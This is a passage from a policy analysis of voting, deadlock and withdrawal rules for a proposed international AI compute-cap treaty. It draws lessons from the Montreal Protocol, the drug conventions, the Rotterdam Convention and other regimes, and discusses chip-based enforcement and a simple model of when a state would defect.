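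A parallel cap would be more useful against a smaller holdout, or for a short time. The treaty could let any group of members adopt a lower cap among themselves and have the secretariat inspect their compliance. The group could commit to the cap for six months and extend it only if the remaining members joined. Each government would then know that the others in the group were complying and that it would not be bound indefinitely while a rival trained larger models.

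Inspection would be a considerable improvement on Wassenaar, whose members rely mainly on one another's customs and licensing offices. It might persuade cautious governments to move first when the holdout was only a few months from agreeing. But a government that wanted larger models could wait until the six months ran out.

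## Majority votes in practice: the Montreal Protocol and the drug conventions

The Montreal Protocol and the UN drug conventions let a majority impose a new limit on members that voted against it, whereas any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is newer, can block one. Governments have repeatedly tightened the Montreal Protocol's limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but have never held a vote to do it. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs does hold votes under the drug conventions, and in December 2020 it loosened the controls on cannabis by 27 votes to 25.

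### How the Montreal Protocol tightens a limit

The ozone layer filters out dangerous ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to limit their use of two groups of chemicals that damage it: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays, and halons, which put out fires. They expected the science to change, so Article 2(9) lets the parties revise the timetable for each chemical through "adjustments":

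1. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the proposal, as long as the supporters include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
4. The decision binds every party six months after the UN formally notifies them, unless the decision sets a different date.

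DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that an adjustment is unusual because it binds even the states that voted against it. Treaties normally either let states opt out of a new rule or wait for each state to ratify it.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals that the treaty already controls. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By September 1999, according to DeSombre, 170 states had joined the Protocol but only 99 had ratified its 1992 amendment. The newest amendment, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are climate-warming substitutes for older chemicals. Ten years later, 23 of the 198 parties had still not ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

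Each new compute cap would resemble an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, since the body would be changing a number already in the treaty. But under the Protocol's standard periods, an adjustment takes effect at least a year after it is proposed, so a compute treaty could copy the rule only with much shorter deadlines.

### The test that governments dropped

The 1987 treaty instead required the two thirds in favour to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. UNEP's history, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer 2012*, explains that this gave too much power to the largest users. In 1990 the parties replaced this condition with the two majorities (Ozone Secretariat, *The London Amendment (1990)*).

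Applied to AI, the 1987 test would require supporters to account for at least half of all training compute. No single country used half of the world's CFCs, so the largest users had to act together to block a change. The United States has more than 70% of AI compute, so it could block a change alone.

The replacement rule is harder to adapt to compute caps. Roughly three quarters of the Protocol's parties are developing countries, so they could reach two thirds without any developed country's vote. The separate majority required among developed countries protects them as a group but gives none of them a veto.

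An AI treaty might instead divide its members into countries whose companies train the largest models and all the others. If the first group had eight members, a proposal would need five of their votes, and the United States and China could not block it together. If those two countries were the group's only members, each would have a veto. Negotiators would probably spend more time on who belonged to the first group than on the voting rule.

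### Who supplies the evidence

The Montreal Protocol requires a review of the scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence at least every four years. In 1989 the parties set up expert panels to do this. There are now three, covering the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and economics. UNEP describes the members as volunteers from governments, industry and civil society in developed and developing countries. The technology panel also reports every year and answers technical questions from the parties.

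Industry specialists are most useful on the technology panel, because they know whether a substitute works in a real refrigerator or aircraft and what it costs. They also have obvious interests in the answer. In November 2025 Kuwait warned of conflicts of interest and bias in the group that estimates funding needs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). But companies that sold substitutes gained from tighter limits, so they had reason to challenge a competitor that called a chemical irreplaceable.

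A panel on training compute would have fewer such rivals to draw on. Companies that specialise in small models might gain from a low cap, but most engineers who understand frontier training work for companies that a low cap would hurt.

Even respected experts have limited influence when money is at stake. In 2026 the technology panel estimated that helping developing countries comply would cost $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion over the next three years. The United States called the scenarios "maximalist", and China objected to grouping countries by how much they consumed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The total was little more than half of the panel's low estimate, though not necessarily too low,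 since some governments had argued that previous budgets far exceeded what countries needed.

The ozone panels also have a source of evidence that a compute body would lack. Scientists can measure the chemicals in the air and compare the results with what governments report. For HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, the two figures differ by 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes, and the panels have not been able to explain the gap. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so a compute panel that received false records might never find out they were false.

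### What the parties changed

The table shows some of the main adjustments. The figures come from UNEP, DeSombre, the text of the 1990 changes in a Marine Mammal Commission compendium, a United Nations notice of the 1997 changes, and the treaty's later timetables. The limits are for developed countries unless otherwise noted.

| Meeting | Chemical | Previous rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs | Halve use by 1999 | Halve use by 1995, end it by 2000 |
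| London, 1990 | Halons | Freeze use | End use by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs | End use by 2000 | End use by 1996 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons | End use by 2000 | End use by 1994 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide | Cut use by 25% by 2001 | Cut use by 25% by 1999 |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs, in developing countries | End use by 2040 | End use by 2030, except for a small allowance for servicing equipment |

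The controls on halons changed the most. In 1987 governments considered halons so essential that they could agree only to a freeze, but in 1992 they agreed to end halon use in developed countries within two years. UNEP concludes that governments had underestimated both how much they needed to cut and how quickly industry could adapt. By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

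Most of the later reductions took place without a new decision, because each timetable specified them years ahead. Governments had to agree only when they wanted to go faster. Under the 1987 treaty, a planned 50% cut in CFCs would take effect unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Opponents of the cut therefore had to win a vote to stop it, whereas a fixed compute cap would stay in place until supporters of a reduction won one.

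### Why nobody has voted

In 2012 UNEP wrote that the parties had adopted every decision by consensus, and it credited their cooperative spirit. Kemp (2014) argues instead, in *Framework for the Future*, that the possibility of a vote can produce agreement even if nobody calls one, because an objector that expects to lose does better to trade its consent for a concession before the vote.

Kemp contrasts the Protocol with the UN climate talks. In 1991 Saudi Arabia blocked the talks' rules of procedure because they allowed majority voting, and Grist adds that Kuwait and other oil producers joined it. The talks have relied on consensus since. When the chair of the 2012 climate conference ignored Russia's objections and declared agreement, Russia retaliated the next year by blocking one of the negotiating bodies for two weeks. A chair can apparently override an objector without a voting rule,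 but the objector will then dispute the procedure as well as the decision.

The contrast supports Kemp's argument but doesn't prove it. Replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing CFCs, so climate negotiators would have found agreement harder under any voting rule. No great power has resisted an ozone adjustment firmly enough to make the others vote, so nobody knows how one would respond to losing a vote.

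A dispute over a committee seat brought the parties close to the Protocol's first vote. In November 2025 the Eastern European group could not agree on a candidate for the committee that reviews compliance. Czechia nominated itself, with the support of 24 other countries, and Russia objected. The meeting ran past midnight without a solution, and the parties postponed the choice until July 2026. At the July session, Megumi Seki, the head of the secretariat, said she hoped they could avoid a vote.

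The parties did avoid a vote. After Uzbekistan withdrew its candidacy, the Eastern European group agreed on Azerbaijan, and the meeting elected it by acclamation. The session lasted 50 minutes, according to UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026). This fits Kemp's theory, but the parties still took eight months to fill one seat because they were reluctant to vote. A compute treaty should therefore make the vote automatic after a fixed period, as the book draft does after 24 hours.

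### Exemptions, delays and payments

Governments also accepted tighter limits because the treaty reduced the cost of complying. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. A Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, pays these countries' extra costs, such as the cost of converting a factory to a different coolant. The fund had contributed more than $3.8 billion by 2018, according to *Montreal Protocol at 30* (Birmpili, 2018). Developed and developing countries each have seven seats on the committee that runs it.

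The treaty lets a developing country notify the secretariat that it cannot comply because promised money or technology has not arrived. The compliance procedure against it then stops until the parties have considered the case. This gives donors a reason to pay, since a developing country may be excused from its obligations if they don't.

Parties can also ask for exemptions for essential uses. In 1992 they set up a process to evaluate these requests, and DeSombre notes that they have refused several. Use can continue for decades where no good substitute exists. Aircraft still carry one type of halon to put out fires, more than thirty years after developed countries stopped making new supplies for most purposes.

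Countries that stayed outside the treaty faced trade restrictions. From 1990 parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from these countries, and from 1993 exports to them as well. In November 2025 the parties imposed a trade penalty on a member for the first time, suspending North Korea's trade in HCFCs because it had repeatedly exceeded its limits.

Trade measures could work for chips, but delays and exemptions would be much riskier under a compute cap. Damage to the ozone layer accumulates gradually, so a few more years of refrigerators in a poor country did only a little harm. But a single training run above the cap might produce a catastrophically dangerous model. A compute treaty could give poor countries more time to file reports or install monitoring equipment, but not permission to exceed the cap.

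Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poor ones to give up CFCs. A compute treaty would have to direct its payments differently, because the companies that would lose most from a cap are among the richest in the world, and few governments would be willing to compensate American technology companies. Payments could more realistically go to countries that host inspectors or forgo data centres, and those countries could also receive access to the AI services that the treaty permits.

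### A majority of two: cannabis in 2020

The UN drug conventions sort substances into schedules, each with its own set of controls. A World Health Organization (WHO) expert committee reviews the medical evidence and recommends changes. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, then accepts or rejects each recommendation. Under the 1961 convention, which covers cannabis, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough to accept one.

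Cannabis was in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of that convention for 59 years, according to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*. Schedule IV holds drugs such as heroin that governments consider especially dangerous and of little medical use. In January 2019 the WHO sent the commission eight recommendations, including one to take cannabis out of Schedule IV. The commission postponed the vote twice and held a long series of meetings with more than 600 experts from over 100 countries before voting on 2 December 2020. *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020), a statement by the UN's drug office, UNODC, gives the results.

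| Recommendation | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
| Move dronabinol, a form of cannabis's main active ingredient, to the 1961 convention | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Remove cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| Exempt cannabidiol products with almost no active ingredient | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |

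The four other recommendations never came to a vote of their own, mostly because they depended on the one about dronabinol. The experts had designed them as a package, so the defeat of the dronabinol recommendation removed several proposals at once. To avoid this, a compute panel that recommended a lower cap and a new way of counting compute should ensure that each makes sense without the other.

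The one successful recommendation would have tied 26 to 26 and failed if one supporter had voted no instead. It would also have failed under the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances, which requires two thirds of all the commission's members to approve such changes. The great powers were split. Global Ganja Report's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs deschedules cannabis*, an article on a cannabis news site, lists the United States among the supporters and Russia and China among the opponents.

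The decision changed very little for the 25 governments that voted against it. Cannabis remained in Schedule I, so all of the convention's ordinary controls still applied, and governments could keep stricter laws. The vote removed a label that discouraged medical research but did not require any government to legalise the drug. None of the opponents left the convention over it.

A vote to lower a compute cap would put much more pressure on the governments that lost the vote, because they would have to stop training runs that had been allowed. A vote to raise the cap looks more like the cannabis decision, since cautious governments could keep a lower limit for their own companies, but that would not protect them from a dangerous model trained elsewhere. A two-vote margin would therefore be a weak basis for moving the cap in either direction, though it might be enough for a reporting form or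 a minor counting rule.

The commission was also slow, taking about 22 months to vote on the WHO's recommendations. At the tenfold yearly rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 70-fold in that time. UNODC's *2020 CND Decision 63-14* (2020), which postponed the vote a second time, cites the complexity of the recommendations and the need to clarify their consequences. Governments could easily say the same about algorithmic progress, so majority voting would help little unless the treaty also limited postponements.

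### Substitutes and rivals

Substitutes for CFCs helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, as the usual explanation holds, but in the 1980s they were often unavailable or seemed too expensive. Birmpili, writing as head of the Ozone Secretariat, counts 240 sectors that used ozone-depleting substances and argues that the treaty itself gave companies the signal to invest in alternatives. The American manufacturer DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came out in favour of global limits in 1986. DeSombre explains that American producers expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. Companies developing substitutes also stood to sell more of them.

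A compute cap would also encourage innovation, but of a kind that could defeat its purpose. Replacements for CFCs let customers keep their refrigerators while the ozone layer recovered. The obvious substitute for a larger training run is a more efficient one. If researchers find a way to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute, developers could offer customers models as dangerous as those the cap was meant to prevent, without exceeding it.

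Some substitutes might be safer, such as narrow systems for designing drugs or predicting the weather. They could replace part of what companies hope to earn from more capable general models, but they would do less for a government that wants the world's most capable system because it fears a rival will build one first.

That fear had no real equivalent in the ozone negotiations. Armed forces used halons to fight fires on bases, aircraft and ships, but no country could gain a decisive advantage over another by continuing to use them. Losing an ozone vote meant higher costs for some of a country's companies, whereas a government that lost a vote on compute might believe it was giving up its security, especially if it suspected its rival of cheating.

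A compute council could therefore adopt the Protocol's procedure more readily than it could match the Protocol's record of easy agreement. By seeking consensus first and then voting, the council could overrule a single objector, and a requirement for two majorities would keep one group of states from imposing a cap on the other. The prospect of losing a vote should encourage most members to compromise, much as Kemp describes. It would probably have less effect on the United States or China, because the other members would know that calling a vote could lead either country to leave.

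## What happens when members cannot agree

Members of a compute treaty could fail to adopt a new cap under any voting rule. They might postpone the vote, fall short of the required majority, or avoid a vote because they expect the losing side to leave the treaty. The old cap would then stay in force while training methods kept improving.

### What a delay costs

Suppose training becomes *g* times more efficient each year and members leave a cap of *C* unchanged for *T* years. A training run at the cap then achieves as much as a run of *C* × *g*ᵀ would have achieved at the start. The table gives *g*ᵀ for the low end of Epoch AI's range (2×), the rate Scher and colleagues use (3×) and the working figure (10×).

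| Delay | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the life of an emergency change in the draft AI treaties | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.2 |
| 27 months, from the Salisbury poisoning to the new chemical schedules | 4.8 | 12 | 180 |
| Seven years, about one IPCC assessment cycle | 130 | 2,200 | 10 million |

The seven-year figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether such gains could continue that long, and a cap might itself slow them. But even at the lowest rate, after seven years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow roughly what 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP allows today, which is more than three times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

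Members who expect delays can allow for them by setting a lower cap. If they expect a year between decisions and never want the cap to be too loose, they would have to set it at a tenth of the level they consider safe, making it ten times stricter than necessary on its first day.

### Twenty years of deadlock over asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention, which has 167 members, governs trade in hazardous chemicals. When a chemical is listed in its Annex III, each government receives information about it and decides whether to allow imports, so listing does not itself ban the chemical. Exporting countries must make their companies comply with these decisions. A committee of experts recommends chemicals for listing, and the conference of all members decides by consensus whether to list them.

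In February 2005, the committee recommended listing chrysotile (white asbestos), a carcinogen, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* page. The conference agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria, but it failed to list it at that meeting or any of the nine since. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) calls this the committee's longest-running proposal.

The objectors have changed. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Of these, only Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan still objected in May 2025, but Russia, Belarus, India and Laos did too. Under consensus, every objector has to give way at the same meeting, so persuading them one at a time may achieve nothing.

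*BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33 countries and the EU spoke in favour of listing chrysotile at the 2025 meeting. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that it was harmful, although the conference had accepted the evidence 19 years earlier. India, Laos, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan cited chrysotile's importance to their economies. Members put the question on the agenda for their next meeting.

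Trade unions and the aid group Solidar Suisse complained that the asbestos lobby cites the failure to list chrysotile as a sign that it is safe to use. If members failed to lower a compute cap, developers could mislead people in the same way by describing any model trained below it as meeting the international standard.

Consensus has not blocked everything. In 2025 the conference listed a form of fenthion, a pesticide that had been on its agenda for ten years. A few governments had objected that they had no other way to control the quelea, a bird that destroys crops. One observer wondered whether help with alternatives had changed their minds.

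### Attempts to change the voting rule

The conference has never agreed on whether it may vote on matters of substance. The passage on voting in its rules of procedure is in square brackets, which means members have not accepted it. Until they do, they need consensus to decide these matters. In 2025 they also postponed the question of whether to allow voting.

Some members have tried to change the treaty instead. The Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments* page lists a 2016 proposal by 12 African governments to amend the article on changing annexes. The proposal was withdrawn in 2019. Switzerland, Australia and others then proposed a separate Annex VIII for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference could not agree to list. Members that ratified the change could have added chemicals to the new annex by a three-quarters vote, according to the sponsors' Rotterdam Convention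 (2023) brochure.

Adopting the new annex also required three quarters of the votes. On 12 May 2023 it received 92 out of 132, or 70%, seven too few (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). India said afterwards that the 40 opponents represented more than half of the world's population.

Some governments that resisted the vote did not oppose listing asbestos. Argentina and Iran wanted to postpone the decision on Annex VIII in 2023, but supported listing chrysotile in 2025. At the same 2025 conference, Argentina opposed listing mercury and Iran opposed listing methyl bromide, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). A government may want to keep its veto for the one chemical it cares about, even if other governments use theirs to block listings it supports. Members of a compute treaty would probably behave similarly, so the founders should not count on adding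 a voting rule later.

### Setting a date for the vote

The Rotterdam Convention allows a vote on an amendment only as a last resort. In 2023, 30 governments wanted to defer the matter, and many argued that members had not yet exhausted efforts to agree. A fixed negotiating period, like the 24 hours in the book draft, would prevent that argument.

Opponents can still delay a vote through procedure. Russia twice appealed against the president's decision to hold the 2023 vote, and members had to settle each appeal by secret ballot. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023), this took several hours in all. In 2025, during a dispute over Eastern European nominations, Russia asked for a secret ballot and a check that enough members were present. Too few were present, so the vote could not take place and the region's nominations failed.

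The book draft is vulnerable to the same tactic. Its quorum is ten of the 15 council members, so even eight supporters of a lower cap, a majority of the whole council, could not hold a vote if the other seven stayed away. The treaty could drop the quorum and instead require at least six votes in favour, the smallest number that can change the cap under the current draft.

A deadline can also help the opponents of a proposal. In 2025 Kazakhstan suggested removing any item from the Rotterdam agenda if members had not settled it after three ordinary meetings. Such a rule would have ended the discussion of chrysotile long ago, but Kazakhstan withdrew the suggestion after a debate.

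### Treating silence as consent

Under a silence procedure, opponents have to act to stop a change. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, calls its version tacit acceptance. Amendments to its 1960 convention on safety at sea needed formal acceptance by two thirds of members, and governments were so slow to respond that amendments failed to take effect. Under the 1974 convention, a change to most technical rules that members adopt by a two-thirds vote takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of them object, or objectors control at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

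Tacit acceptance works well when governments are slow or indifferent, as most are about most shipping rules. Determined opponents fight a rule before it is adopted. In October 2025, IMO members met to adopt charges on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which would have taken effect through tacit acceptance. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, and members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

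A compute treaty would need different thresholds and shorter periods than the IMO's. If objectors with half of all compute could stop a change, the United States would have a veto, as it would under the Montreal Protocol's original test. The 1974 convention allows at least a year for objections and then six more months before a change takes effect, and a cap would loosen about 32-fold in that time at the working figure. A two-week objection period, with objections from a third of the members needed to stop a change, would suit a small council better.

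### Adopting a proposal unless everyone objects

Under reverse consensus, a proposal takes effect unless every member opposes it. The World Trade Organization uses this rule for reports on trade disputes. Under the earlier trade agreement, the losing country could block a report. Since 1995, members have had to adopt each report unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to.

The United States found another way to block the system by refusing to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals body, since appointing them still requires ordinary consensus. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new cases. A country that lost a dispute could then keep the report from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body could not hear.

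In a compute treaty, reverse consensus would let the secretariat's proposed cap take effect unless every council member rejected it. This would end deadlock over the cap but give the secretariat a great deal of power. In the seven-member example, where the existing cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, the Director-General could impose any cap between 10²² and 10²⁵·⁴, because at least one member would prefer it to the existing cap. If five votes were enough to reject a proposal, the range would narrow to between 10²³ and 10²⁵.

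The EU uses a similar rule for some penalties on governments that break its budget rules. The European Commission's recommendation stands unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it. This rule would probably suit a compute council better than full reverse consensus, but governments would still fight over who became Director-General. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China must agree on that appointment, so either could leave the post empty. The treaty would also need a fallback for the appointment, such as having a deputy serve until they agreed.

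### Letting objectors opt out

Members of the International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a government that objects within 90 days does not have to follow the new limit. In 1982 the members voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway objected and later resumed commercial whaling. Japan also objected, then withdrew its objection under American pressure. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

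Even the Rotterdam Convention lets members opt out of a new annex, or a change to any annex except Annex III, by declaring that they cannot accept it. The asbestos listing falls under Annex III, so members cannot opt out of it, which may be one reason why governments defend their veto over it so firmly.

The whaling moratorium protected many whales even though a few countries kept hunting. A compute cap would achieve much less if the country with the largest training runs opted out, and that country's rivals would probably not observe the cap for long.

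A limited opt-out might still be better than driving a government out of the treaty. If members lowered the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, for instance, an objector could remain bound by the old cap and continue to admit inspectors. The other members would then know that it was training models with at most ten times the compute the new cap allowed. Each opt-out should expire after a few months, because otherwise a government could opt out of every reduction, and the gap between its cap and everyone else's would keep growing.

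### Temporary measures that expire

Governments may accept a temporary limit more readily than a permanent one, but an opponent can then wait for it to expire. This could happen under Scher and colleagues' draft. Suppose the Director-General lowers the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP after learning of a more efficient training method, and China supports the reduction but the United States does not. The change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it, so the United States can restore the 10²⁴ cap by withholding approval, even though the new method still exists. China could do the same to a reduction that only the United States supported.

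The Director-General might try to issue the order again, which the draft neither clearly allows nor forbids. The United States could not recall the Director-General for this without China's agreement, but it could refuse a second term.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the UN Security Council's renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel's mandate ended the next month. The sanctions themselves had no expiry date, so Russia could not end them by vetoing a renewal. Under a compute treaty, emergency reductions could likewise stay in force until the treaty's council replaced them, while emergency increases expired after thirty days. A member that vetoed a replacement would then keep the reduction in force rather than end it.

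The Security Council applied a related idea to Iran after the 2015 nuclear agreement. It lifted its sanctions, but they would return thirty days after a complaint from one of the agreement's participants unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China objected but could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions. They refused to recognise them, and the rule could not make either country enforce them.

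Another clause in Scher and colleagues' draft favours caution when the two governments disagree. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and either government can veto an addition. Developers could not use a new, more efficient method in those runs until both governments accepted it, so what they could achieve under a fixed cap would grow more slowly during a dispute. However, the list does not apply to smaller runs, and inspectors would have to recognise unlisted techniques in developers' code.

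### Chips that fall back on stricter rules

Hardware could apply a default automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures, each with a separate processor that monitors the chips. The processor could enforce rules such as a limit on training compute, and would accept new rules only if the governments in charge had signed them cryptographically.

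*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers what would happen if those governments could not agree on new rules. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, such as three months, to make users install the latest version. In the simplest design, chips would stop working if no new version arrived. Any government with a veto could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips. The threat would be especially dangerous if it came from a government that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips.

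A majority of the governments could instead be allowed to extend the old rules. This would keep the chips running but leave an outdated compute cap in force. If one or two signatures were enough for an extension, a government could also cheat by agreeing to stricter rules and then secretly extending the old ones for some of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures, or having chips prove which version they are running.

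Petrie and colleagues also describe a third option, a permanent "baseline ruleset" that chips would fall back on when approval expired. Small clusters could still run any program. Larger ones could run only work that the authorities had already approved, such as using a particular model with particular safeguards. People could therefore keep using much of today's AI, but developers could not train new frontier models until governments agreed on new rules.

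The baseline would reverse the bargaining over a cap, because a government that wanted larger models would need the others' agreement, and any government that wanted to stop frontier training could withhold it. Aarne and Petrie think the baseline might make majority voting easier to accept, since an outvoted state could use it instead of the new rules. But they doubt that major states would accept a system that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

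That doubt seems justified, especially for the United States, whose companies would lose the most. A milder fallback, such as a cap at half the previous level, would have a better chance. The technical problems are also serious. Governments could not reliably force users to update the baseline, so a mistake in it might be permanent. A model that governments had approved irrevocably might later prove dangerous, and chips already in use would lack the new controls.

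### When a member leaves

Even this hardware could not stop a determined country from leaving the treaty. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave by producing them without the controls, though other members would have some time to react. Treaties that rely on law alone are easier to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

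Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would gain by breaking an agreement. It gives continued cooperation a value of 1. *W* is the value of winning an AI race, *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first state to break away would win if there were no catastrophe. Staying is better if:

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, the state should stay unless its chance of winning is above 74%. If *W* is 2, that threshold falls to 56%. The model describes a state that cheats in secret. A state that leaves openly would give its rivals more warning, so its chance of winning would probably be lower.

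The same formula gives a rough limit on how large a loss a majority can impose. If *W* is 1.5, *d* is 10% and *p* is 60%, leaving is worth 0.81, so a state that lost a vote would stay only if the new cap reduced the value of cooperation by less than 19%. If a long notice period and a duty to disable large chip clusters before leaving cut *p* to 50%, the majority could impose a loss of up to about 32%.

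The model is crude, since it assumes two equal rivals and treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. But it shows why the governments most opposed to a lower cap may also be the hardest to keep in the treaty. A government that thinks the danger is small has less reason to vote for a lower cap or to stay. With *W* at 2 and *p* at 55%, a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would narrowly prefer to stay, but one that put it at 1% would gain by leaving even if it had never lost a vote.
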